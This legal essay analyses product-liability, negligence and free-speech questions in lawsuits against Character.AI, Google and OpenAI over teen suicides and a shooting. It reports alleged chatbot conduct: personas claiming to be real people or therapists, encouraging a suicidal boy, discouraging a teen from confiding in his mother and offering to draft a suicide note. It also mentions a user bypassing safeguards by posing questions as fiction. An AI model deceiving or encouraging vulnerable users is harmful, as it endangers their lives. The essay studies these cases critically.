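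Strict liability covers only products, but negligence covers services too, so a company that persuades a judge that its chatbot is a service can still face a negligence claim. Similarly, the judge in the Los Angeles social media litigation dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but let the negligence claim go ahead, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google negligent. Plaintiffs still want chatbots classed as products, because strict liability doesn't require them to prove that the company was careless, and it applies to suppliers and retailers as well as the maker.

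Lawyers divide defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is an error in one unit, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. This category fits chatbots badly because every user gets the same model. Even a reply that breaks the company's own published rules, which a plaintiff might compare to the cracked bottle, results from the design, because the software selects words partly by chance. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger that they would not otherwise know of. A design defect affects every unit, and most chatbot suits rely on this kind.

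Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, compared with a safer design the company could have used. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for this kind of weighing in a 1947 negligence case. A precaution is required if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss.

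States differ on which test they use and on who must prove what. Florida's Supreme Court favours consumer expectations. California uses both tests. Its Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The American Law Institute's newer summary of the law, the Restatement (Third) of 1998, instead requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, and some states follow it.

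A jury applying the consumer expectations test might easily find that no parent expects a companion app to answer a child's talk of suicide with endearments. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI can argue that how a language model should respond to a person in crisis is a question for experts, and that people have no settled expectations of a technology that reached the public in late 2022.

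### The rule for software and books

A chatbot company's first defence is that it hasn't sold a product. A ChatGPT user never receives a copy of the model, which OpenAI can change overnight. Much of what the chatbot does, such as tutoring or drafting letters, is work people would otherwise hire someone to do. An accountant or a doctor owes clients reasonable care and is not strictly liable for a bad result.

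The companies also rely on a line of cases that distinguish ideas from products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and ate wild mushrooms. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them. The court reasoned that the book's paper and binding were a product but the information in it was not, and that strict liability for ideas would deter people from publishing them. It also rejected the negligence claim because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

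*Winter* has an exception that may help plaintiffs. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products after pilots who relied on them crashed. The Ninth Circuit accepted those rulings because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about compasses. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot resembles the compass when it calculates a dose, but it is more like the book when it talks about grief.

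Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Courts have disagreed about how this applies to apps. In 2023 a California state judge called Facebook more like a service, while the federal judge overseeing the national social media litigation looked at each feature separately and found that some were similar enough to tangible property. The European Union's revised directive treats software as a product from December 9, 2026. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would do something similar for AI systems.

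### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, which Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued in May 2025. She was deciding the companies' motions to dismiss, so she took everything that the plaintiff, Megan Garcia, alleged as true.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters modelled on the TV series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. Within a couple of months he was withdrawing to his bedroom, and he gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents confiscated his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told a character that he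 loved her and would come home to her. The character urged him to come, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia alleged that the app's makers had built it to seem human. Characters stuttered, made sounds such as "Uhm", showed the moving dots that indicate someone is typing, and often insisted they were real people. Some presented themselves as licensed therapists.

The companies argued that Character.AI was a service and that its characters' words were not a product. Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from her complaints that the app did not check ages, offered no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the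 app". She wrote that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that the alleged design defects had made them possible. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), a summary of the order by lawyers at Winston & Strawn, stresses that the holding is limited to claims about such defects.

The distinction has little legal authority behind it. Conway relied on a Florida trial court's ruling, in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit, that the Lyft app was a product. Conway also relied on a magistrate judge's recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended that case before any district judge adopted the recommendation.

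Her reasoning that the defects made the conversations possible also seems too broad. A printing press makes the mushroom encyclopedia possible, but that does not make the encyclopedia's errors product defects. Her distinction works well for features such as age checks, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot tells an adult. It works poorly for human mannerisms, because an "Uhm" is part of the text, and a character's claim to be a real person is a statement. A defendant can fairly say that a language model's design is largely a tendency to produce certain words.

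Still, the comparison with a book has weaknesses, because an author writes one text for all readers and can't see who is reading. Character.AI's software composed each message for one boy after processing what he had just written, and the company could have changed its behaviour for every user at once. Those are the usual reasons for holding a manufacturer liable, and they apply even when the danger reaches the user as words. Cases will be harder when the plaintiff objects only to a subject of conversation. In one of the newer suits against OpenAI, a Lebanese father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Under Conway's approach, he would have to identify a feature that made those discussions dangerous.

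The negligence claim raised a different problem, because Florida law generally imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant, such as a hospital, has taken custody of that person. Garcia conceded that the companies never had custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty in the Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" must take reasonable precautions if they can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the companies knew of the dangers, partly from warnings by Google's own researchers, and released the app anyway.

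Most of the other claims also survived. The companies objected that Garcia had not shown that she ever read software warnings, but Conway knew of no authority requiring her to plead that. Her allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger was enough at that stage. Conway dismissed one claim for good, that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct was directed at Sewell while his mother was not present. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

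### Google's part

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. Google refused to release LaMDA to the public. The two left in 2021 to start Character.AI, and Google later supplied the company with computing power. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's model and rehired both men.

One of Garcia's two theories against Google was that it had made a component of the product. A component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a design that became defective as a result. Conway noted that it would not be enough that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed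 without Google's specialised chips.

Her other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. On knowledge, Conway pointed to internal Google reports about the dangers of LaMDA. On substantial help, she found that Google's cloud services were tailored to Character.AI's needs. She contrasted this with the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which held that Twitter did not aid terrorists merely by letting them use a service open to everyone.

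Google's best reply is that knowing the risks of its own model is not the same as knowing that another company is selling a defective one. It could have argued this after discovery. The component theory applies more widely, because many companion apps run on a model rented from a larger company. On Conway's reasoning, a company that only sold access to its model on standard terms would probably not be taking part in the app's design, though it could still be liable if the model itself were defective. A company that helped a customer adapt the model to a companion app would face a greater risk of liability.

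In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in principle to settle with families in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, including Garcia, so the evidence will not be tested at trial. Particle.news' *Google and Character.AI Reach Settlements in Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that they did not disclose the terms and admitted no liability. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, so it does not bind other judges. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope about the outcome of such suits, but Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* expected plaintiffs' lawyers to keep pressing these claims.

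### Weighing a hard stop

One feature plaintiffs say chatbots lack is a hard stop. If a chatbot's software estimated that a user was under 18 and detected that the user was writing about suicide, a hard stop would make the chatbot drop any character it was playing, give the number of a crisis line and refuse to continue that conversation. Is a chatbot without a hard stop defectively designed?

The alternative is clearly feasible, since filters that detect such messages already exist and chatbots already refuse some requests outright. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best known of the California cases, the parents' lawyers contrast ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text with its continued conversations about suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's guidelines once required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that the company changed them in 2024 to keep such conversations going.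 If so, OpenAI had the safer design and abandoned it, though it may have had good reasons.

The filter's main drawback is the conversations it wrongly interrupts, rather than the engineering it requires. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users, and 1,500 of them show signs of suicidal intent. That is 0.15%, the share that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 for its users of all ages in a given week. If the filter catches 90% of those 1,500 and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else, it interrupts 1,350 teenagers who are in danger and 9,985 who are not, or about seven mistaken stops for each correct one. Some of the 9,985 are writing an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*, and some are grieving for a friend.

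If the stops prevent two deaths, the benefit is about $26 million, since federal transport regulators value a statistical life at roughly $13 million. If the system costs $2 million to run, the hard stop is worth having unless the average mistaken stop does more than about $2,400 of harm. An interrupted essay does far less harm than that, so the plaintiff wins easily with these numbers.

But the whole calculation depends on the assumed two deaths. The company's strongest argument is that a hard stop may itself cause deaths. A teenager who confides in a chatbot late at night may have nobody else to talk to, and crisis lines train their counsellors to keep a caller talking. If cutting off 1,350 teenagers leads to two deaths that a longer conversation would have prevented, the benefit disappears. A plaintiff might do better to propose a softer design, in which the chatbot continues the conversation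 but stops role-playing, stops expressing affection and keeps steering the user towards a person who can help.

A plaintiff would want the company's internal tests of different responses, records of what users did after its filter flagged them, and testimony from specialists in suicide prevention. Results from long conversations would matter most. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, which suggests that single-message tests would prove little. Only the companies have most of this evidence, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Missing evidence about risks and benefits hurts the company's case in California and the plaintiff's under the Restatement (Third).

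Plaintiffs can also point to safety measures that companies adopted later. In November 2025, for example, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In federal court, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove a defect, but can use it to show that the measure was feasible if the company disputes that. California's state courts, where the suits against OpenAI are concentrated, allow later measures as proof of a defect in strict liability cases.

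### Suicide after long conversations

A maker is liable for a defective design only if the defect caused the injury. A plaintiff must prove that the defect was a cause in fact, which in California usually means a substantial factor in bringing about the harm, and that the causal link is close enough for the law to recognise. Both are hard to prove when the injury is a suicide. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between a defendant's wrong and the death. Many now make an exception if the wrong produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, and a California appeals court adopted a version of that exception in 1960.

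Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and over several months came to confide in it about suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They also allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note.

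OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards by pretending his questions were for fiction. It also argued that he had broken its terms, which required a parent's permission and barred users from evading its protections. The argument about the terms is the weakest, since a company can hardly claim it couldn't foresee a teenager ignoring them. The argument about his history is much stronger, because if Adam would probably have died anyway, OpenAI did not cause his death, however badly the chatbot behaved.

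Defendants can also make this argument statistically. At the rate OpenAI estimated, more than a million of its users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Some of them will die by suicide whatever a chatbot does, so the fact that one of them talked to ChatGPT beforehand does not by itself prove that it caused the death. In suits over medicines, courts ask whether the drug can cause the illness before they ask whether it did so in a particular patient. Defendants will want courts to follow the same order in chatbot cases. Researchers have had only a few years to study chatbots, and a judge may exclude an expert whose opinion goes beyond the research.

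OpenAI can also cite a California case, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal son without referring him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him, because they were not professional therapists and had no control over him. OpenAI can argue that if a pastor who knows a young man well has no such duty, it has none either. The Raines' answer is that they allege the product itself made things worse, not that OpenAI failed to rescue someone, and *Nally* did not involve a product or any encouragement.

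The families have a dated record of every exchange, which gives them an advantage over earlier plaintiffs who blamed a film or a video game for a death. Jurors can compare the chatbot's replies on the last night with its replies months earlier. A plaintiff who survived can also testify. In a July 2026 suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness does not defeat his claim, because the law holds wrongdoers responsible for the harm they cause even when the victim was unusually vulnerable, but it does give OpenAI a rival explanation for what happened to him.

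The suits have multiplied quickly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five private complaints in the October week when eight states sued. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that week over the Lebanese boy's death and two users' alleged mental health injuries. By December 1 the courts had coordinated 33 suits to proceed together in San Francisco, according to the Focal. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. No jury appears to have heard any of these cases, and no court seems to have published a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product under California law.

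### Crimes against other people

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Victims' families have sued OpenAI, alleging that he used ChatGPT as he prepared. According to press accounts of his chat logs, he asked when the student union was busiest. OpenAI argues that it owed the victims no duty.

This position has considerable legal support. Generally, a person has no duty to control someone else to protect a third party, unless they have a special relationship with one of them. The best-known exception is the California Supreme Court's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, which requires a psychotherapist to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. It rests on a professional relationship that a general chatbot doesn't have with its users. An adult's deliberate crime also breaks the chain of causation more readily than a suicide does, because the killer is a separate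 wrongdoer whom the law already holds fully responsible.

The closest precedent also favours OpenAI. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the Sixth Circuit rejected claims against the makers of video games, a film and websites after a 14-year-old shot three classmates dead in Kentucky. The judges thought his reaction to the material was too unusual for the companies to have foreseen. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that Character.AI cited similar rulings in its defence, arguing that courts had consistently dismissed suits blaming media for a minor's suicide or killing.

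The families can use Conway's reasoning, since Florida's zone-of-risk rule protects anyone whom an activity foreseeably endangers. They can also argue that ChatGPT, unlike a video game, received the killer's questions. But any visitor can find out when a building is busy, and the answer is harmless when almost anyone else asks. To prove causation, the families would have to show that the killer would not have attacked, or would have harmed fewer people, if ChatGPT had refused to answer. To prove a defect, they would probably have to show that a reasonable system would have put his messages together and recognised a plan.

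The more the company knows, the stronger the case for a duty. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who went on to carry out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It had considered telling the police but decided against it, and families have also sued over that decision. Foreseeability is much easier to argue in that case, although a court might still hold that knowledge alone creates no duty to report. One drawback of a broad duty is that companies would have reason to pass more of their users' private conversations to the police.

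Suicide and murder cases therefore raise different legal questions. In a case like the Raines', the company allegedly harmed its own user, so a court can more easily find that it owed some kind of duty, and the argument is about whether the chatbot made a difference. In the Florida State cases, a judge could rule that the company owed the victims no duty and dismiss the suits before anyone examines the evidence.

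### What Character.AI's bankruptcy does to claimants

Winning a claim is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It blamed high costs, potential litigation liabilities and its dealings with regulators. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. So lawsuits contributed to the collapse, but the company would have been in trouble without them, because its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million and its computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025.

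The filing triggered an automatic stay, which halts private lawsuits against the company and bars new ones. Drazen's *Liability, Insurance, and the Automatic Stay* (2026) describes how an injured person's claim then depends on a different court with different priorities. A family that wants money from the company must file a claim in the bankruptcy by the court's deadline. *Character AI Lawsuits*, a page by the plaintiffs' firm Gibbs Mura, tells families who were not part of the January settlements that they still have time to act. That may well be true under the ordinary time limits for suing, but a family that misses the bankruptcy deadline can lose its claim against the company much sooner. If the company disputes an injury claim, the family keeps its right to a jury trial, which takes place in a district court rather than before the bankruptcy judge.

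Injury claimants are normally unsecured creditors, who share what remains after secured lenders, the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts, such as some wages and taxes, have been paid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2, 2026) says that a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would pay over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, and Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. That looks close to the total of the two bids, but if the August losses continued until the planned closing at the end of December, they would use up over $20 million. Injury claims that nobody has yet valued would compete with the other debts for the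 rest.

Claimants probably cannot pursue the buyer either. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction raised the price, also required a court finding that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale. A teenager whom the chatbot harmed in 2025 could then see the same app, with the same characters, under an owner that is not liable for that harm. The court had scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8, so none of this was final in early December.

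A bankruptcy judge can lift the stay so that a plaintiff can sue the company to collect from its liability insurer. The stay also does not normally protect defendants who are not bankrupt, here Google and the founders, though claimants may have to ask a judge to confirm this. Families suing over Camp Mystic, a Texas summer camp, sought that confirmation for the camp's individual owners and operators, The Texas Lawbook reports. Google also cannot use a Chapter 11 plan to escape its own liability without the claimants' consent, because the Supreme Court ruled out such releases in the Purdue Pharma case in 2024.

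The bankruptcy therefore makes Conway's rulings on Google more valuable than they looked in 2025. For a family that did not settle, the component theory may now be the main way to sue a defendant with money, but the family would have to persuade another judge to accept it.

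## Does the First Amendment block these claims?

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay for what they said. The Supreme Court settled this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it overturned a libel award that an Alabama city commissioner had won against the newspaper. A chatbot company can therefore raise a free speech defense whether the plaintiff is a bereaved parent or an attorney general, potentially in all of the October 2026 suits that Bernard and Hendrix counted.

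If a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, a court cannot impose liability for its content just because a jury finds it harmful. Either the output must fall into one of the few categories that get little or no protection, such as fraud, defamation and incitement, or the liability must survive strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Few laws pass that test. If the output is not speech, the ordinary rules on negligence, defects and deception apply without these limits.

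No court appears to have thrown out a chatbot injury suit on free speech grounds, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on the defence. The defence will probably defeat some claims about ideas and information, but it should be much weaker against claims about missing safety features or false advertising.

### The *Garcia* order

Character Technologies made free speech a main defence when it moved to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit in January 2025. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes its argument that her claims "would impose liability for expressive content". The company pointed to earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and its lawyer wrote that the "medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News.

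In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway first asked whose First Amendment rights were at stake. The chatbot has none, and she cited a 1983 appeals ruling that a talking cat was not a person under the Bill of Rights. The company relied instead on its users' right to receive speech. People in court normally cannot assert somebody else's rights, but judges make exceptions for sellers whose customers would lose access to what they sell. Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had let challenge an Oklahoma law against selling weak beer to men under 21.

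That helped the company only if its users were receiving speech. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, but in her view they had not explained how these were similar. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Social media companies are protected when they choose which posts to carry, because those choices are themselves expression. Conway reasoned that all speech, even plain words, must express something, and the defendants had not shown that Character.AI's output did.

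She also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 decision on social media curation. Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that example than to software that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a viewpoint. But Barrett only raised the question, and a concurring opinion does not bind lower courts.

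Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it wasn't. The company could have tried again with evidence about how it trained the model and what it meant the characters to convey. Conway also left open how much protection the output would get if it were speech, and whether Garcia's claims would survive that protection. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) writes that the court resolved the case cleanly as a design defect, but the ruling only let claims proceed. The free speech group FIRE backed an immediate appeal, but the case settled first.

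In the same week, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in the libel case *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the two decisions. The Georgia judge applied the actual malice rule, which exists only because the First Amendment limits libel suits, and so seems to have assumed that the First Amendment covers chatbot output. Conway would not decide that point.

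### Arguments for protection

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment can protect a chatbot's output because of the rights of the company that made it, but more importantly because users have a right to hear that output and to use the chatbot to produce speech of their own. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* likewise reports that access to output involves users' freedom to receive information.

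The listeners' argument has a good precedent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress required Americans to ask the post office to deliver any communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. The Supreme Court struck down the law because of the recipients' rights, without needing to find that the foreign senders had any. By analogy, a language model's lack of rights should not matter if an American wants to read what it writes. The analogy is incomplete, though, because a person wrote the propaganda and meant something by it.

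*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) helps answer another objection, that chatbots are too interactive to resemble books. California had banned the sale of violent video games to children, and argued that players take part in the violence. The Supreme Court answered that interactive stories were nothing new and struck down the ban. It also found California's psychological studies inadequate because they showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. A state restricting what chatbots discuss with teenagers would need better evidence.

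Courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what readers do. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued over the song "Suicide Solution". A California appeals court rejected the suit, holding that the lyrics were protected because they did not urge anyone to act immediately. In 1987, a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against *Hustler* magazine over the death of a 14-year-old who had imitated a dangerous sexual practice it described. These rulings protect publishers even if they could foresee that some readers might be vulnerable, because otherwise nobody could publish anything disturbing without risking liability.

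Several critics of Conway's order worry about what a government could do if AI output were not speech. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a repost of a piece by law professor Jane Bambauer, says that Florida obviously could not ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting officials decide what an AI may say. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) stresses how widely people now use AI to find information and communicate.

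The governor example shows that output needs some protection, but not that Garcia's suit should have failed. The Supreme Court held in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) that a government generally may not punish only disfavoured viewpoints, even within a category of unprotected speech. A court could strike down a ban on criticising the governor as viewpoint discrimination and still let a jury decide whether a companion app needed an age check.

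### Arguments against protection

Law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating. The company has built a system that can produce almost any statement, including ones its staff have never thought of or would reject. He compares the company to a parent, whose child's remarks do not express the parent's own thoughts. He would still give chatbot output some protection, though less than a person's own speech, because restricting it limits what people can hear.

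TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made a similar argument in a brief in *Garcia*. It added that free speech law, like copyright law, should deny protection to work without a human author. The comparison is weak because the two laws have different purposes. For example, a newspaper has a First Amendment right to print facts that nobody can copyright. The clinic's advice that judges should wait for evidence was better, and Conway's cautious wording was close to that approach.

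Evidence about training could help either side. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of their own. A plaintiff will argue that a companion app that learns to give lonely people whatever keeps them talking works the same way. But companies also write guidelines about what their models should say and refuse, and train the models to follow them. Those guidelines reflect the kind of human choices about content that Barrett was looking for, even though no human chooses each sentence.

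Plaintiffs can avoid much of this dispute by objecting to missing features, such as age checks, instead of what the chatbot said. Even if the output were speech, a court might not have to apply strict scrutiny to require such features. In June 2025, a month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify users' ages. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations with a 14-year-old would therefore be stronger than a complaint about gloomy philosophical ones.

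Her complaint about human mannerisms is harder to separate from speech, because the Supreme Court has long protected how people express ideas as well as the ideas themselves. If output is speech, a company could argue that a jury penalising it for a character's "Uhm" would be regulating style. The moving dots that imitate typing are easier to treat as a product feature, because they convey no message.

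The California case *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) may matter more than any of these to the suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener who found its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him on the freeway and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and rejected its free speech defence. In *McCollum*, the appeals court distinguished *Weirum* partly because the station had urged its listeners on as events unfolded, while Osbourne had recorded his song years earlier for anyone who bought it. A chatbot that encourages one suicidal teenager, in reply to what he has just typed, is more like the station's live broadcasts than Osbourne's recording.

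### False claims and the sale of a chatbot

Free speech is a much weaker defence against deception claims. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection than other speech, and false or misleading advertising gets none. If an attorney general proves that a company lied in its marketing about how safe its chatbot was for children, the court does not have to decide whether the chatbot's output is speech.

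The deception claim in *Garcia* was less straightforward because it concerned the characters' own claims to be real people and therapists. Garcia brought it under Florida's consumer protection act. Conway let it proceed because Garcia had identified specific examples and alleged that her son thought the characters were real. Conway noted that Garcia never alleged he believed the therapist characters were licensed, so the finding rested on the company's choice to make the characters seem human.

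Garcia's son was a child paying $9.99 a month for a service that, by her account, told users they were talking to a person. A false statement that keeps a customer paying looks much more like fraud than like fiction. Character Technologies could have replied that fictional characters often say false things, and that an actor who claims on stage to be a prince deceives nobody, but theatregoers know they are watching a play. Conway did not rule on whether such statements are fraud or fiction, and a court might treat an adult who had read a clear notice differently.

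### The Florida State University suits

The claims in *Garcia* mixed expression with design, while the suits over the Florida State shooting focus more on information. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in federal court in Tallahassee. Her claims include negligence, battery, defective design and failure to warn. State authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing, location, the gun and ammunition, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026).

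OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the FSU shooter was planning and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In a motion against three related suits, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). No ruling on these motions appears to have been published by early December 2026.

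OpenAI has a reasonable free speech case on these facts. The First Amendment protects the publication of true information even when some readers will misuse it. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems to have answered neutrally, and that the questions did not obviously reveal an intent to kill. The incitement exception also fits poorly, because it requires words directed at producing imminent lawless action, and it is unclear who at OpenAI directed anything.

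Joshi's nearest precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a contract killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man*. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, holding that the First Amendment does not protect detailed instructions intended to help murderers. The publisher had conceded that intent for the purposes of the ruling, but OpenAI makes no such concession. Joshi will probably have to show that ChatGPT's replies, read together, went beyond what a search engine or library would supply, or that OpenAI ignored signs of a plan.

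Her word "conduct" may point to a better route. If OpenAI had a duty to raise an alarm and did not, a court could hold it liable for its silence without punishing anything ChatGPT said. But establishing such a duty is difficult. Judges also try to avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on another ground, so the judge could dismiss the suits for lack of a duty and leave the First Amendment status of chatbot output unsettled, as Conway did.

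### Claiming the output and disowning it

A company that raises both the First Amendment and Section 230 can seem to contradict itself. It may claim free speech protection by saying that the output expresses its own choices, but to win on Section 230 it must say that the output is information somebody else provided.

A business that carries other people's words can consistently take both positions. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, although the readers wrote them. Social media companies make the same argument about posts, and most appeals courts to consider it since *Moody* have not found it contradictory. The exception is the Third Circuit, in *Anderson v. TikTok*.

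When a chatbot quotes a newspaper about the plumber, the company can likewise claim that choosing the quotation was its own expression, while the words were the newspaper's. It cannot make this argument if its model invented the plumber's conviction. The more the company insists that its training and guidelines shaped the sentence, the more clearly it admits responsibility for creating it. The plumber's lawyer could then use the documents the company produced to prove expression against its Section 230 defense.

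Relying on users' rights removes the contradiction, because a company can defend a reader's right to receive a sentence without saying who wrote it. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*. But the argument supports only a free speech defense, and to use Section 230 the company still has to identify someone else who provided the content. Volokh thinks the First Amendment generally protects AI output but Section 230 does not. Even if the First Amendment applies, the plumber could sue for libel, because false accusations get only limited protection. He would have to prove fault.

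A ruling that chatbot output is not speech seems unlikely to defeat a Section 230 defence, because Section 230 covers "information" whether or not the First Amendment protects it. A court could find that a retrieved address or stock price expresses nothing and still hold that somebody else provided it. Tran suggests that companies avoid testing Section 230 partly because such a ruling would destroy both their Section 230 and First Amendment defences. But companies have more to fear from winning the argument that output is their own expression, since that finding could be used against them in every later dispute over Section 230.

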